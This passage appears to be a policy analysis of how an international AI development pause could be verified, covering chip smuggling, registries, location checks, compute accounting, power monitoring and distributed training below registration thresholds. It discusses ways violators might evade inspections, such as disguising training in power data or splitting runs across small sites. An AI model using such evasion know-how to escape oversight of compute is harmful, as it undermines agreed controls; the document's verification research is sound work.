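According to *China’s ambitious AI push faces supply roadblock in Nvidia chip haul*, Bloomberg asked more than a dozen people familiar with American investigations or the Chinese black market about plans to gather a large number of restricted chips in Xinjiang. All of them thought that some banned chips were in China, but they doubted that the country could coordinate a covert network on the scale required. Even if they are right, China could still have a few hundred thousand banned chips scattered among many firms, which would pose a different problem from the same number in one secret data centre.

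Diversion has continued since the period covered by Epoch AI's estimate. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes acquired at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. These quantities are tiny beside Epoch AI's estimate, but C4ADS considers them almost certainly an undercount because it included only chips that appear explicitly in the documents it could obtain. The findings do not help to determine whether total diversion is low or high.

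### When the buyer's government has signed

Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, as Epoch AI notes, so sellers can advertise online and speak to reporters. Under a pause, the Chinese government would be obliged to prosecute them. Private buyers would have to hide chips from the police at home as well as from customs officers abroad, and could no longer find sellers by searching a marketplace. This would make a market of the present size difficult to sustain.

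Plan A would also change the demand for smuggled chips. Many firms buy them for ordinary business because they cannot get enough good chips lawfully. These firms could instead buy chips openly and use them in a licensed data centre, so the remaining buyers would mostly be people who wanted to avoid monitoring. Investigators would have fewer cases to follow and better reason to take each one seriously. But if an agreement kept the lawful supply very small, ordinary firms would still have a motive to smuggle.

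These changes matter less when the government is the buyer. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls* summarises a New York Times investigation, which found that units of the Chinese military sought advanced chips in about 500 of 3,800 procurement records. The records run from 2019 to 2025, so some may predate the controls, but they show that the state is part of the demand. A state that secretly wanted more chips during a pause could protect its suppliers from prosecution, but it would still need to get the chips from countries that were now policing the trade together, or from factories under inspection. If other governments intercepted a shipment, they would have evidence of a treaty violation, which is more serious than evading a foreign country's export rules.

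Present smuggling rates therefore poorly predict how many chips would leak each year under a treaty, and probably overstate how many would reach private buyers. They are a better guide to how many chips would already be unaccounted for when the treaty took effect.

A long public negotiation could add to that number. Gardizy and Liu report in *Nvidia, Oracle Race to Get AI Chips Out of U.S.* that Nvidia and cloud companies hurried to ship equipment out of the United States before an American rule limiting computing capacity abroad was due to take effect in May 2025. Oracle asked suppliers to send unfinished products for assembly overseas. These companies were acting lawfully, but a government that expected a pause would have a similar incentive to move chips before anyone began to count them, and more ways to do it quietly.

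A comment defending Plan A, in the discussion of *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, says the plan's forecasters assumed a competent diversion programme set up before the deal when they estimated a secret project's computing power. Even then, they expect the project to have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. The assumption is suitably pessimistic about intentions, but the estimate still depends on how many chips such a programme could collect before inspections began. Governments could reduce that uncertainty by securing sales records and counting large clusters while still negotiating.

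### Ways to track chips

Five measures recur in proposals for controlling chips. They differ most in what they can do about chips already in use.

| Measure | Chips covered | Chips already sold | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration and consolidation | All AI chips in clusters above the agreed size | Yes, if owners report them or inspectors find them | Needs no new technology, but no agreement requires it |
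| Chip registry | New chips from the fab onwards, and declared older ones | Only after declaration | Feasible with serial numbers and inspections, but no international registry exists |
| Transfer controls | Chips that change hands or cross a border | Yes, from their next sale or move | In force as national export controls, with large leaks |
| Location checks | Chips with suitable security features | Some, if the owner installs the software | Nvidia software for its recent Blackwell-class chips, as of February |
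| Expiring licences | Mainly new chips designed for the purpose | Very few | Still at the design stage |

#### Declaration and consolidation

Declaration at entry addresses the existing stock of chips. Owners report their chips, and the government checks the reports against the sales records of chip makers and distributors. The chips are then consolidated at a limited number of sites, where inspectors can check serial numbers against the declaration and continue monitoring. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only the MIRI draft includes this step. Plan A, which is not one of the eight, also includes it.

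Under the MIRI draft's timetable, states would monitor the largest clusters first because they are the easiest to find and the most dangerous. Monitoring would begin on the first day for clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more and reach those of 1,000 by about the tenth day. The draft's legal deadline for all clusters above 16 is 120 days, but the smallest are not expected to be registered until the second year. Sixteen H100s could complete a good deal of prohibited post-training in that time.

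Foreign inspectors would also need access to records that their own country doesn't control. American companies can tell them who first bought an Nvidia chip, but the equivalent records for Huawei's chips are in China. A government that wanted to hide domestically made chips could falsify both its declaration and the sales records used to check it. Inspectors could still compare the sales figures with the factory's output, its purchases of imported memory and the number of chips they found in data centres.

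Koopmanschap and Barten observe that if a registry records every chip made after this first count, no new chips can join the hidden stock, and inspectors need to search only for those that escaped the initial declaration. If the registry later failed, inspectors would have to search for newer chips too.

#### A chip registry

After chips are declared, a registry records who holds each one and where, and officials update it whenever a chip changes hands or moves. For a new chip, the record would begin at the fab and continue through testing, packaging and installation in a monitored site. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this as technically sufficient today, because few companies make the essential components and governments could halt production at any factory they could not track. Seven of the eight proposals they compare include a registry of chip locations.

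Plan A would track chips through ordinary business regulation. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would register with their government and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell. Some critics called this the beginning of a surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the United States already regulates addictive medicines in much the same way, by registering and inspecting their manufacturers and pharmacies. It concedes that those rules produce a lot of paperwork and occasional severe shortages. AI chips have far fewer manufacturers and large buyers than medicines do, and people would not need a licence for a phone or laptop.

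An inspection at installation shows only where a chip is that day, so a register becomes inaccurate if chips are moved after they are checked. Liu (2025) reports that brokers bought restricted chips through shell companies, and that one $120 million order was large enough to trigger an on-site check by Nvidia. Epoch AI still counts that order among the chips that reached China. An agreement would therefore need repeated counts and a rule that owners must account for any missing chips.

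Governments have not yet built such a system even for export controls. In 2025 CNAS proposed requiring American companies to notify the government of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip, and thought existing law allowed this. More than a year later, C4ADS was still calling for meaningful checks on the end user after a sale. The obstacle has been more administrative than technical. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while the American agency responsible for enforcing export controls had $55 million a year to do so.

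#### Controls on transfers

Transfer controls restrict who may receive a chip. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a rule under which governments would by default refuse any transfer to a place outside the monitoring system. The rule would also cover older chips when their owner tries to sell or export them, but not chips that stay where they are. Of the five measures, transfer controls are the most developed in law and have the longest record of evasion.

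In January 2026 the US government moved from presumptively refusing exports of the H200 to China to considering them case by case. The H200 is a powerful Nvidia chip, one generation behind the most advanced. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, cite an estimate that Chinese buyers could obtain almost a million of them under the new policy. Sellers must identify the final users and restrict resale, so the rules already include parts of a tracking system, but Tang and Tran doubt that anyone can verify compliance once the chips are in China. A pause with inspection rights would make this easier, but inspectors would first have to find any chips whose buyers had ignored the conditions.

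Controls on the physical movement of chips do not stop a company from renting a cluster in another country, which Tang and Tran describe as the easiest option for firms that cannot buy hardware. Under a pause, renting would be more of a monitoring problem than a tracking one, because the chips would be in a declared data centre and inspectors there would have to check what the customer was running.

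#### Location checks

A location check lets a chip's owner prove roughly where the chip is without a visit. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random message. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the landmark measures the time taken. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes time *t*, the distance *d* between chip and landmark cannot exceed

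*d* = *c* × *t* / 2,

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A reply after ten milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. Signals in optical fibre travel about a third slower, which brings the realistic limit down to about 1,000. Measurements from several landmarks narrow the area further. An owner can delay a reply and make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make a distant chip seem near, provided that the key never leaves the chip.

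According to Tang and Tran, early versions of location checks are accurate to within a few hundred miles. That may be enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but it leaves doubt near borders and cannot distinguish a declared data centre from a secret one in the same province. Location checks are therefore much more useful against smuggling between countries than against a government that diverts chips within its own territory.

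Nvidia has developed software that can indicate which country a chip is operating in. As of February 2026, the software appeared to work only on Blackwell-class chips, the generation after the H100 and H200, and Nvidia emphasised that it could not disable a chip. CNAS had proposed making regular location checks a condition of importing controlled chips. Owners could add the software to some chips already in use, but someone hiding a chip has no reason to install it.

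Experts whom Tang and Tran consulted see the technique mainly as a way to decide where to look first. A reply from the wrong country would justify an investigation. A missing reply is harder to interpret, because the chip may have broken, lost its connection or gone into storage. A register would help investigators see whether just one chip had stopped replying or a thousand sold to the same buyer had.

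#### Licences that expire

A chip with an expiring licence works only for a limited period before it needs a new authorisation code, so a diverted chip becomes useless even if nobody finds it. Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "offline licensing" for the version that runs on a chip's built-in software. They say it would reduce the need for inspectors to be present continuously, and three of the eight proposals they compare include it.

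Plan A would give the codes to the rival country. American chips would need encrypted "continue" messages from China, according to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Chinese chips would need codes from the United States, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours. A government that moved chips to a secret site would still need its rival's permission to run them. This works only if the rival knows which chips are in declared sites and withholds codes from the rest, so expiring licences depend on an accurate registry.

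The technology also has to resist people who own the chip and can examine it indefinitely. Kokotajlo acknowledges that governments might worry about a hack or a hidden way around the lock. Astral Codex Ten treats a secure system as an eventual goal that might not be ready in time, and cruder switches as a substitute until then. Even a perfect lock would apply mainly to chips made after engineers finished designing it. Older chips already in China, including smuggled ones, would keep running without a code.

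## Private evasion: forbidden training without a state's help

A private developer who defies a pause can train a forbidden model in a registered data centre or on unregistered hardware. In a registered data centre, inspectors know where the chips are but have to find out what they are being used for. On unregistered hardware, the developer keeps each site below the reporting limit, so inspectors have no routine reason to visit. Training is much faster in a registered data centre, where 10,000 H100s at the 40% utilisation assumed earlier would pass 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in three days and reach the MIRI draft's post-training limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in about seven hours.

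### Accounting for chip time

Inspectors at a registered site need to know whether the declared work happened as described and whether the chips did anything else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate problems, because an operator can report some of its work truthfully and leave out the rest. To find omissions, inspectors use compute accounting. As *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes it, the operator records what its chips did, inspectors check the record, and the operator then has to show that there are too few unaccounted-for chip-hours for a violation.

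The share of chip time that inspectors can leave unexplained depends on the agreement's compute limit. Ten thousand H100s at 40% utilisation perform about 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> useful operations a year. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would take 0.8% of that, so inspectors enforcing the MIRI draft would have to account for more than 99% of the chips' time. To rule out 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of illegal post-training, they would have to leave less than 0.08% unexplained. With a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, they could leave almost 8% unexplained.

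Ordinary breakdowns make it hard to keep gaps very small. According to figures Rahman cites, Meta had 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 H100s. An honest operator would have to document the time lost to each one.

Baker and colleagues designed their methods to catch larger violations, which use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s would perform about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> useful operations in three months, six times the MIRI limit. These methods therefore suit the more permissive proposals better than the MIRI draft.

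### Rerunning samples of declared work

Inspectors can check a declared training run by repeating small parts of it. The operator saves the program, the training data and copies of the model at successive stages. Inspectors pick a stretch between two copies at random, run it again and compare their result with the operator's. If a share *f* of the recorded work is false and inspectors check *n* random samples of equal size, the chance that they miss every false one is

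(1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If *f* is 0.8%, the probability that 500 checks would all miss is about 2%. Sampling therefore takes little effort, but it works only if the operator cannot rewrite the record after learning which parts the inspectors have chosen.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Cankaya of MIRI, proposes a way to record a data centre's activity so that the operator cannot later change the record undetected. Network taps copy the data passing along the data centre's cables and compute a hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal the data. Inspectors receive only the hashes, while the operator stores the full data. When inspectors challenge a random sample, the operator feeds that sample into an isolated computer, which reruns the work and reports only facts that both sides agreed to disclose. Cankaya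 designed the system for rival states that each expect the other to cheat and to steal secrets.

Cankaya argues that the sampling puts a secret violator at a disadvantage, because inspectors need to catch only one false record to expose it. Cheating is not worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the expected gain. A private company can face prosecution and the loss of its business, so even a modest chance of detection may deter it.

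A later audit may still come too late. A three-day run could be over weeks before anyone checked it, and the developer would by then have the model. Controlling what leaves the site is therefore important. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting taps on every information-carrying wire between a cluster and the outside world. They say the taps guard against the removal of a hidden workload's results but do not directly prevent the workload. If the weights of a forbidden model never leave the site, the government can still delete them after an audit uncovers the run. Further taps on the links between chips could capture parts of the computation itself.

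Limits on the links between groups of chips would make a forbidden training run slow as well as detectable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to everything else. Such a group could still handle inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, because sending text requires little data. It could not efficiently join a large training run, in which chips exchange much larger updates to the model. Inspectors would need physical access to install and guard the limits, but would not need to see the operator's code.

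### Measuring power

Training also leaves a pattern in a data centre's electricity use. The chips compute at high power, then exchange results at lower power, and repeat this cycle about once a second. Answering many users' requests doesn't produce this steady rhythm. Inspectors could measure power use by clamping a meter onto the incoming supply, without having to trust the operator's chips or staff.

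Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used simulated data to test whether power readings can reveal AI training. From five minutes of readings, their method identified at least 96% of training runs when the operator made no attempt to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They then tried eight ways of disguising the run, and only one defeated the method. Its strongest version concealed training in up to 73% of the five-minute observations. With a full day of readings, the method still detected at least 87% of those runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The disguise also made learning less efficient, so in small-scale tests the operator needed 93% to 267% more compute to get the same result.

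These results come from a simulated data centre, because Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real one. The forbidden run in their simulation uses nine-tenths of the power available to AI work. A customer who secretly used 1% of a large site would be much harder to detect, and inspectors would probably need meters on individual racks. Any other work whose power use rises and falls in a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

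Sensors on individual chips can detect smaller runs. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current drawn by one chip for 23.4 hours. The detection software learned only from examples of permitted work. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a test of continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 episodes of training interleaved with permitted work, typically within three seconds.

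The same monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if 10,000 separately monitored chips behaved the same way, inspectors would receive more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. They would have to combine readings from many chips or set a stricter test. Kimpson also found that the monitor can miss forbidden training without any warning if training took place during the initial recording used to define permitted work. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise that recording closely.

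### When inspectors cannot verify the work

If inspectors cannot tell what a data centre is doing, the government can order the operator to switch it off. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, expects that a ban on training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to reopen. On this view, a pause is more disruptive while verification is immature, because people would lose access to AI services that the agreement has no reason to ban.

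A less drastic rule would let a data centre reopen for inference only. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, considers it harder to verify that training stays within agreed limits than that chips are only running approved models. But Lui warns against putting most technical and political effort into inference-only verification, since only verifying training limits would allow some training to continue. The MIRI draft would need both kinds of check, because it lets people run existing models and permits supervised training up to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Plan A, which allows frontier training until 2035, depends even more on verifying training.

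According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors still lack a reliable way to confirm from network data that a cluster ran only the declared program, tests for records designed to fool a partial rerun, and secure enclosures for monitored servers. They expect operators to be able to circumvent both built-in chip features and external devices until research on these problems has made substantial progress. Inspectors who rerun declared work also have to account for small differences that can arise when the same model processes the same input twice.

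Cankaya points out that a failed check does not show whether someone cheated, a stray particle flipped a bit or the auditing software made a mistake. The agreement would soon collapse if the parties treated every failed check as a violation, but routinely excusing them would make cheating safer. Cankaya proposes that the parties agree on a sequence of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends in a finding of error or malice, but does not specify the details.

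Most of these difficulties are less serious when the suspect is a private company and its government wants to catch it. The government can seize the records, read the code and question the technicians. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as nearly ready for use, although their effectiveness depends on how many people take part in the violation and how loyal they are. More elaborate technology, such as a machine that both Washington and Beijing trust, is needed mainly to convince other governments that the inspections were honest.

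### The state of the engineering in 2026

The most advanced hardware tests cover racks of servers, not whole data centres. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot the engineering firm is building on one rack of Nvidia H200s, with network taps and a system for rerunning declared work. The start-up Lucid Computing operates a testbed of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes its failures and successes. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* says part of the aim is to learn which combinations of checks survive an attack and at what cost.

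Amodo Design has also tested memory wipes, in which the operator erases everything stored on the chips and servers and inspectors confirm the erasure. Regular wipes would make it harder to carry a hidden training run from one day to the next. The firm's *Memory Wipes* estimates that wiping one of Nvidia's GB200 systems takes about 24 hours, mostly because writing to disks is slow. Without the disks, it would take about 43 minutes. A data centre could not often stop for a whole day, so inspectors would have to keep disks out of the monitored machines or check them in some other way.

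Another approach replaces reruns with mathematical proof. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a system that lets a provider commit to a particular model and then prove that this model produced each response. Anthropic suggests such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. They would cover only the responses an operator submits for proof, so inspectors would still have to account for the rest of the chips' time.

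Cankaya wants a complete system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install. The field is some way from that. According to *Fides* (2026), an open-source test system, Amodo rated only 4 of the 17 strands of engineering that its approach needs as active, and most of the others as not started or not on track. In August, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described the technology's builders as a small group of engineers. The research community is larger. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended a meeting on the subject in May, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). In July, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support this work.

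### Training on scattered hardware

A developer without access to a registered data centre could train one model on chips spread across small sites, which is called distributed training. Chips in a data centre exchange data over links of hundreds of gigabits per second. But in newer distributed methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while before the sites average their changes, so an ordinary internet connection can carry the traffic. In 2026, Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, investigated whether a well-funded developer could use these methods to reach frontier scale without registering any hardware.

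In Rahman's scenario, no site exceeds the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, and each has a connection of only 100 megabits per second. The developer has 740 days, the longest worthwhile run under a pause by the formula given earlier, and the government is actively searching. Nobody has published a training run of the necessary size under such conditions, so Rahman built a simulator, fitted it to published experiments and extrapolated.

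Scattered hardware yields only a fraction of its nominal compute. The simulator expresses this as

*C*<sub>local</sub> = *C*<sub>throughput</sub> × *η*,

where *C*<sub>throughput</sub> is the number of operations that the chips perform, *C*<sub>local</sub> is the number that a single cluster would need for the same training, and *η* is an efficiency between 0 and 1. Efficiency falls because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, because the sites compress their updates before sending them, and because averaging many copies cancels out part of what each has learned. In most of the simulated runs, averaging causes the largest loss.

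Memory limits cause a further loss. Every site has to hold a working copy of the model, or share one with other sites less efficiently, and this restricts the model's size. A large network can therefore end up giving a small model far more training than is useful. Rahman adjusts for this by multiplying *C*<sub>local</sub> by a second factor. The result is the compute that a single cluster would need to produce an equally good model if the developer could choose the best model size.

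| Threshold passed | Sites | Efficiency (*η*) | Equivalent well-planned run in one cluster | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 2 | 80% | 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | $1.6 million |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 34 | 37% | 6.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | $31 million |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 4,706 | 39% | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | $3.8 billion |

The thresholds come from the MIRI draft, the EU's AI Act and SB 53, a California law that requires developers of the largest models to report on their safety practices. Rahman estimates that a developer could exceed all three without owning a cluster large enough to require registration under any existing or proposed rule.

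A training run can pass a compute threshold and still produce a weaker model than its compute would suggest. The $3.8 billion network performs the equivalent of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but a well-planned run of about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP could match the resulting model. That is close to Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Rahman considers this downward adjustment too pessimistic for a moderately overtrained model, since developers often prefer a smaller model that is cheap to run. But this model receives about 51 times the ideal amount of training for its size, so most of the adjustment is probably justified.

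### How reliable the estimates are

The largest comparable public run, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, about half the lowest threshold in the table, a twentieth of the middle one and a two-hundredth of the highest. It appeared after Rahman had built the first version of the simulator, so it was a real test. Its chips spent 94.5% of their time computing instead of waiting for data, and its developers compressed their updates about nine times more than the simulator had assumed, with negligible loss of quality. Rahman revised the simulator accordingly.

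The estimate for 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP therefore goes only slightly beyond what developers have already done. The estimate for 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is much more speculative. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and at most 16 billion parameters, then extrapolated to up to 250 times more copies. More cautious assumptions about one of the techniques would cut the quality-adjusted compute of a 2,000-site network by 49%. Rahman thinks the general finding that scattered hardware can pass the thresholds is robust, but acknowledges substantial uncertainty about the exact figures above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

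Some of the simulator's assumptions favour the violator. It assumes unlimited good training data, but the largest runs would need tens of trillions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), more than developers have so far been able to collect from the open web. Its cost estimates include hardware but not buildings, electricity or staff. However, researchers at Google and elsewhere are still improving distributed training, which could make future runs cheaper.

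The assumed duration of 740 days also matters a great deal. Rahman writes that six-month runs would still exceed the relevant thresholds by wide margins, but this cannot be true of the cheapest configurations in the table. With the same chips, six months provide only a quarter of the computing available in 740 days, so the two-site network would reach about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Passing 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in six months would require three to four times as much hardware, which would still cost only about $5 million to $7 million.

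### The covered-cluster definition and its amendment

The MIRI draft already prohibited this kind of network. It requires registration of any "covered chip cluster", which it originally defined as a set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on the same task over any connection. The draft uses 25 gigabits because few sites other than data centres have internet connections that fast, so ordinary people would not break the rule by accident.

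It is hard to prove that separate clusters are working together. An inspector who finds 16 chips in a building has to treat them as a lawful cluster unless there is evidence that they work with chips elsewhere, and the owner can deny that they do. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) therefore adds a limit that an inspector can check at a single site. A cluster also counts as covered if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes each.

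Some chips have much more memory relative to their speed than an H100. Under the original definition, a small site with such chips could hold a large model and avoid part of the memory penalty. According to Rahman, the amendment reduces the largest model that an unregistered site can hold from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. For a model of the same quality, the violator would need about five times as many sites. In a May paper, Rahman estimates that a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would cost roughly 50% more, which would raise the figure in the table from $31 million to about $46 million. MIRI said in its April announcement that the cost of secretly training frontier-scale models would nearly double.

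The amendment places little burden on everyone else, because research workstations and standard eight-chip servers stay well below 1,280 gigabytes. But it does not affect the $1.6 million estimate or the $3.8 billion configuration, because the hardware in both already falls within the memory limit. The amendment therefore makes mid-sized violations more expensive but not the cheapest one, which more people could afford than any other. To address that violation, negotiators would have to lower the 16-chip limit, which would bring many more lawful users under inspection, or rely on finding the people and chips involved.

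### Strong and weak countermeasures

Rahman rates six measures by their effectiveness against private violators and against states, and by the burden they would place on other people.

| Measure | Against private violators | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit of 1,280 GB | Medium | Medium | Low |
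| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

Rahman recommends the first four and rejects the last two. The high rating for bandwidth caps describes what they might do if governments could impose them. That would mean restricting household internet connections to far below their current speeds, which Rahman considers politically unacceptable. The paper's text counts caps among the measures likely to be ineffective. Traffic monitoring does poorly because most internet traffic is encrypted, so investigators would have to infer its purpose from its volume and route.

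A chip registry works well because scattered training requires more chips than training in a single cluster. A violator would spend about three times as much at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and each extra chip is another item that may be missing from a record. Whistleblower programmes work better when there are more sites, since each site needs people to buy, install and repair the equipment, and any of those people could report the violation.

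Rahman also gives an important role to ordinary criminal investigation, which is not in the table. A network that matched the computing used to train Llama 3.1-405B would need about $441 million of hardware. Investigators already look for people who split large payments into small ones to avoid bank reporting rules, and they could search company accounts for undisclosed chip purchases in a similar way. Rahman expects purchases of this size by private organisations in market economies to be easy to detect.

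All three measures weaken as the project gets smaller. MIRI's announcement calls secrecy highly unlikely, partly because a distributed project would need tens of thousands of sites with technicians visiting each one. But even the $3.8 billion network in Rahman's estimates has only 4,706 sites. Violating the MIRI limit would take two sites and 32 chips. A handful of people could look after them, and a medium-sized company could buy them without attracting much attention.

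### Who could realistically do it

A small group with a few million dollars could afford to pass 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP if it included people who knew how to train large models. With today's methods it would have little reason to, because it could download a model trained with even more compute and improve it on a single cluster of lawful size. This cheaper violation involves no network between sites, so the amendment would not stop it. The group would become dangerous if it had a much more efficient training method or found a way to add a lot of capability to a downloaded model. In either case, restrictions on research would matter more than the search for distributed networks.

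A company with tens of millions of dollars could assemble the 34 sites for a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, but it would have to keep its employees, accountants and investors quiet for up to two years. The resulting model would match one from a well-planned run of 6.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about a sixth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1-405B, which anyone can download. Better methods might still make the new model superior. The company would have to use it in secret, since selling it would invite questions about its origin.

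Only a few private organisations could spend $3.8 billion on chips, and regulators would watch them most closely. They would have to place about 75,000 chips at more than 4,700 sites and recruit a workforce to maintain them. A large AI company willing to take such a risk would find it quicker to misuse the registered data centres it already has, and a customer renting space in one would not have to buy any hardware. The company and the customer would both have to get past the accounting, the sensors and the staff. If a company managed this for long at a site that its own government was supposed to inspect, other states would have reason to ask whether the government was helping.

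## Covert state programmes: what a secret project could build

A government that runs or shelters a forbidden project controls the police and the records, and it can assign land and electricity without a public permit. It can also imprison employees who talk, which makes whistleblower programmes much weaker against states than against private violators.

A government can also stockpile chips before it signs, as Barnett warns, and later refuse to let foreigners count the chips in its military data centres. An honest government could refuse too, so rivals would learn little from a refusal. Barnett takes some hope from the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deeply distrusting each other.

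The AI Futures Project has modelled what a secret state project could achieve under Plan A. Its main case is a Chinese project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. An American project would face similar limits, though it could draw on more chips.

### What limits each step

#### Chips

The plan's forecasters estimate, with 80% confidence, that a competent Chinese effort starting a year before the deal could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. They assume the American government also carries out its part competently. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median is 1.5 million, before any allowance for the chance of detection, so the main case of 500,000 is towards the low end.

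According to IFP, a Washington think tank, about 75% of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. If that were still true in 2029, all other countries together would have about 50 million H100-equivalents. To hide 500,000 of them, China would have to conceal at least 1% of its stock, while the American government would have to conceal a third of 1% of the US stock.

Smuggling could supply part of the Chinese total, since Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled through 2025 is already above 500,000 H100-equivalents. But many of those chips belong to ordinary firms, and they will be several years old by 2029. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* suggests that most AI chips break after about five years of use. If that rough figure is close, a ten-year project would need a second set of chips while inspectors were watching the factories.

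#### Site and power

Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10,000 H100s with a facility drawing about 10 megawatts. At that rate, 500,000 would need 500 megawatts, about half the output of a large nuclear reactor. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so a project assembled in 2029 would need less power for the same computing capacity.

The government could divide the chips among fifty sites of 10,000 chips each. Each site would be less conspicuous, but the project would need more buildings and staff, and it would lose some of its computing power when training one model across all the sites. Rahman's simulated networks lost about 60% of their computing power at the larger scales, but a state that could build larger sites and faster links would lose less.

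#### Researchers

Few people are critical to frontier work, so a government might struggle to recruit them without anyone noticing. It could recruit less prominent people instead, but the work would be slower.

A secret project could also use AI to do some of the work. Under Plan A, lawful companies would eventually sell models as capable as top human experts, but they would monitor how customers used them. One of the plan's authors thinks it would be very hard for a secret project to use those models for AI research without being detected. The project would have to run its own models, on the same hidden chips it needed for experiments and training.

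#### Models and methods

A state could avoid much of the training by stealing a finished model. In testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress, Lohn (2026) argues that China now has more reason to steal AI. Leading models offer a tactical advantage, especially in cybersecurity, and outsiders could not try Anthropic's Mythos, so a government that wanted to know what the model could do would have to steal it. Lohn also lists two other possible targets: algorithms and tacit knowledge of training, which is the practical skill that publications leave out.

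Plan A is meant to keep the weights inside guarded data centres. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander describes outgoing connections so slow that copying a model over the network would take decades, and guards who search people for storage devices. These defences have to work against the host government as well as foreign spies. Barnett notes that a developer would find it much easier than an outsider to extract weights from its own secure hardware, and a state could order a company to help.

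Stealing an expert-level model would greatly speed up the project. If each copy needed eight chips, 500,000 chips could run 62,500 copies at once, which is more than the total number of expert researchers at the leading AI companies in 2025. The plan's estimate that a secret project would be slow therefore depends on lawful projects keeping their models secure.

### Why Plan A's authors expect slow progress

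One reader of the scenario's Chinese branch took it to imply that the secret project would reach top-expert level in about 2043 and superintelligence in about 2044. On the same reading, an unrestrained race would get there in about 2031, a year after the deal takes full effect. The reader asked why the project would need more than ten years to do one year of work. One of the plan's authors replied that computing power is a key driver of progress and the project would have very little of it.

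About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents in the scenario go to AI research. The project's 500,000 are 0.25% of the world total and 0.5% of the part used for research:

500,000 / 100,000,000 = 0.005.

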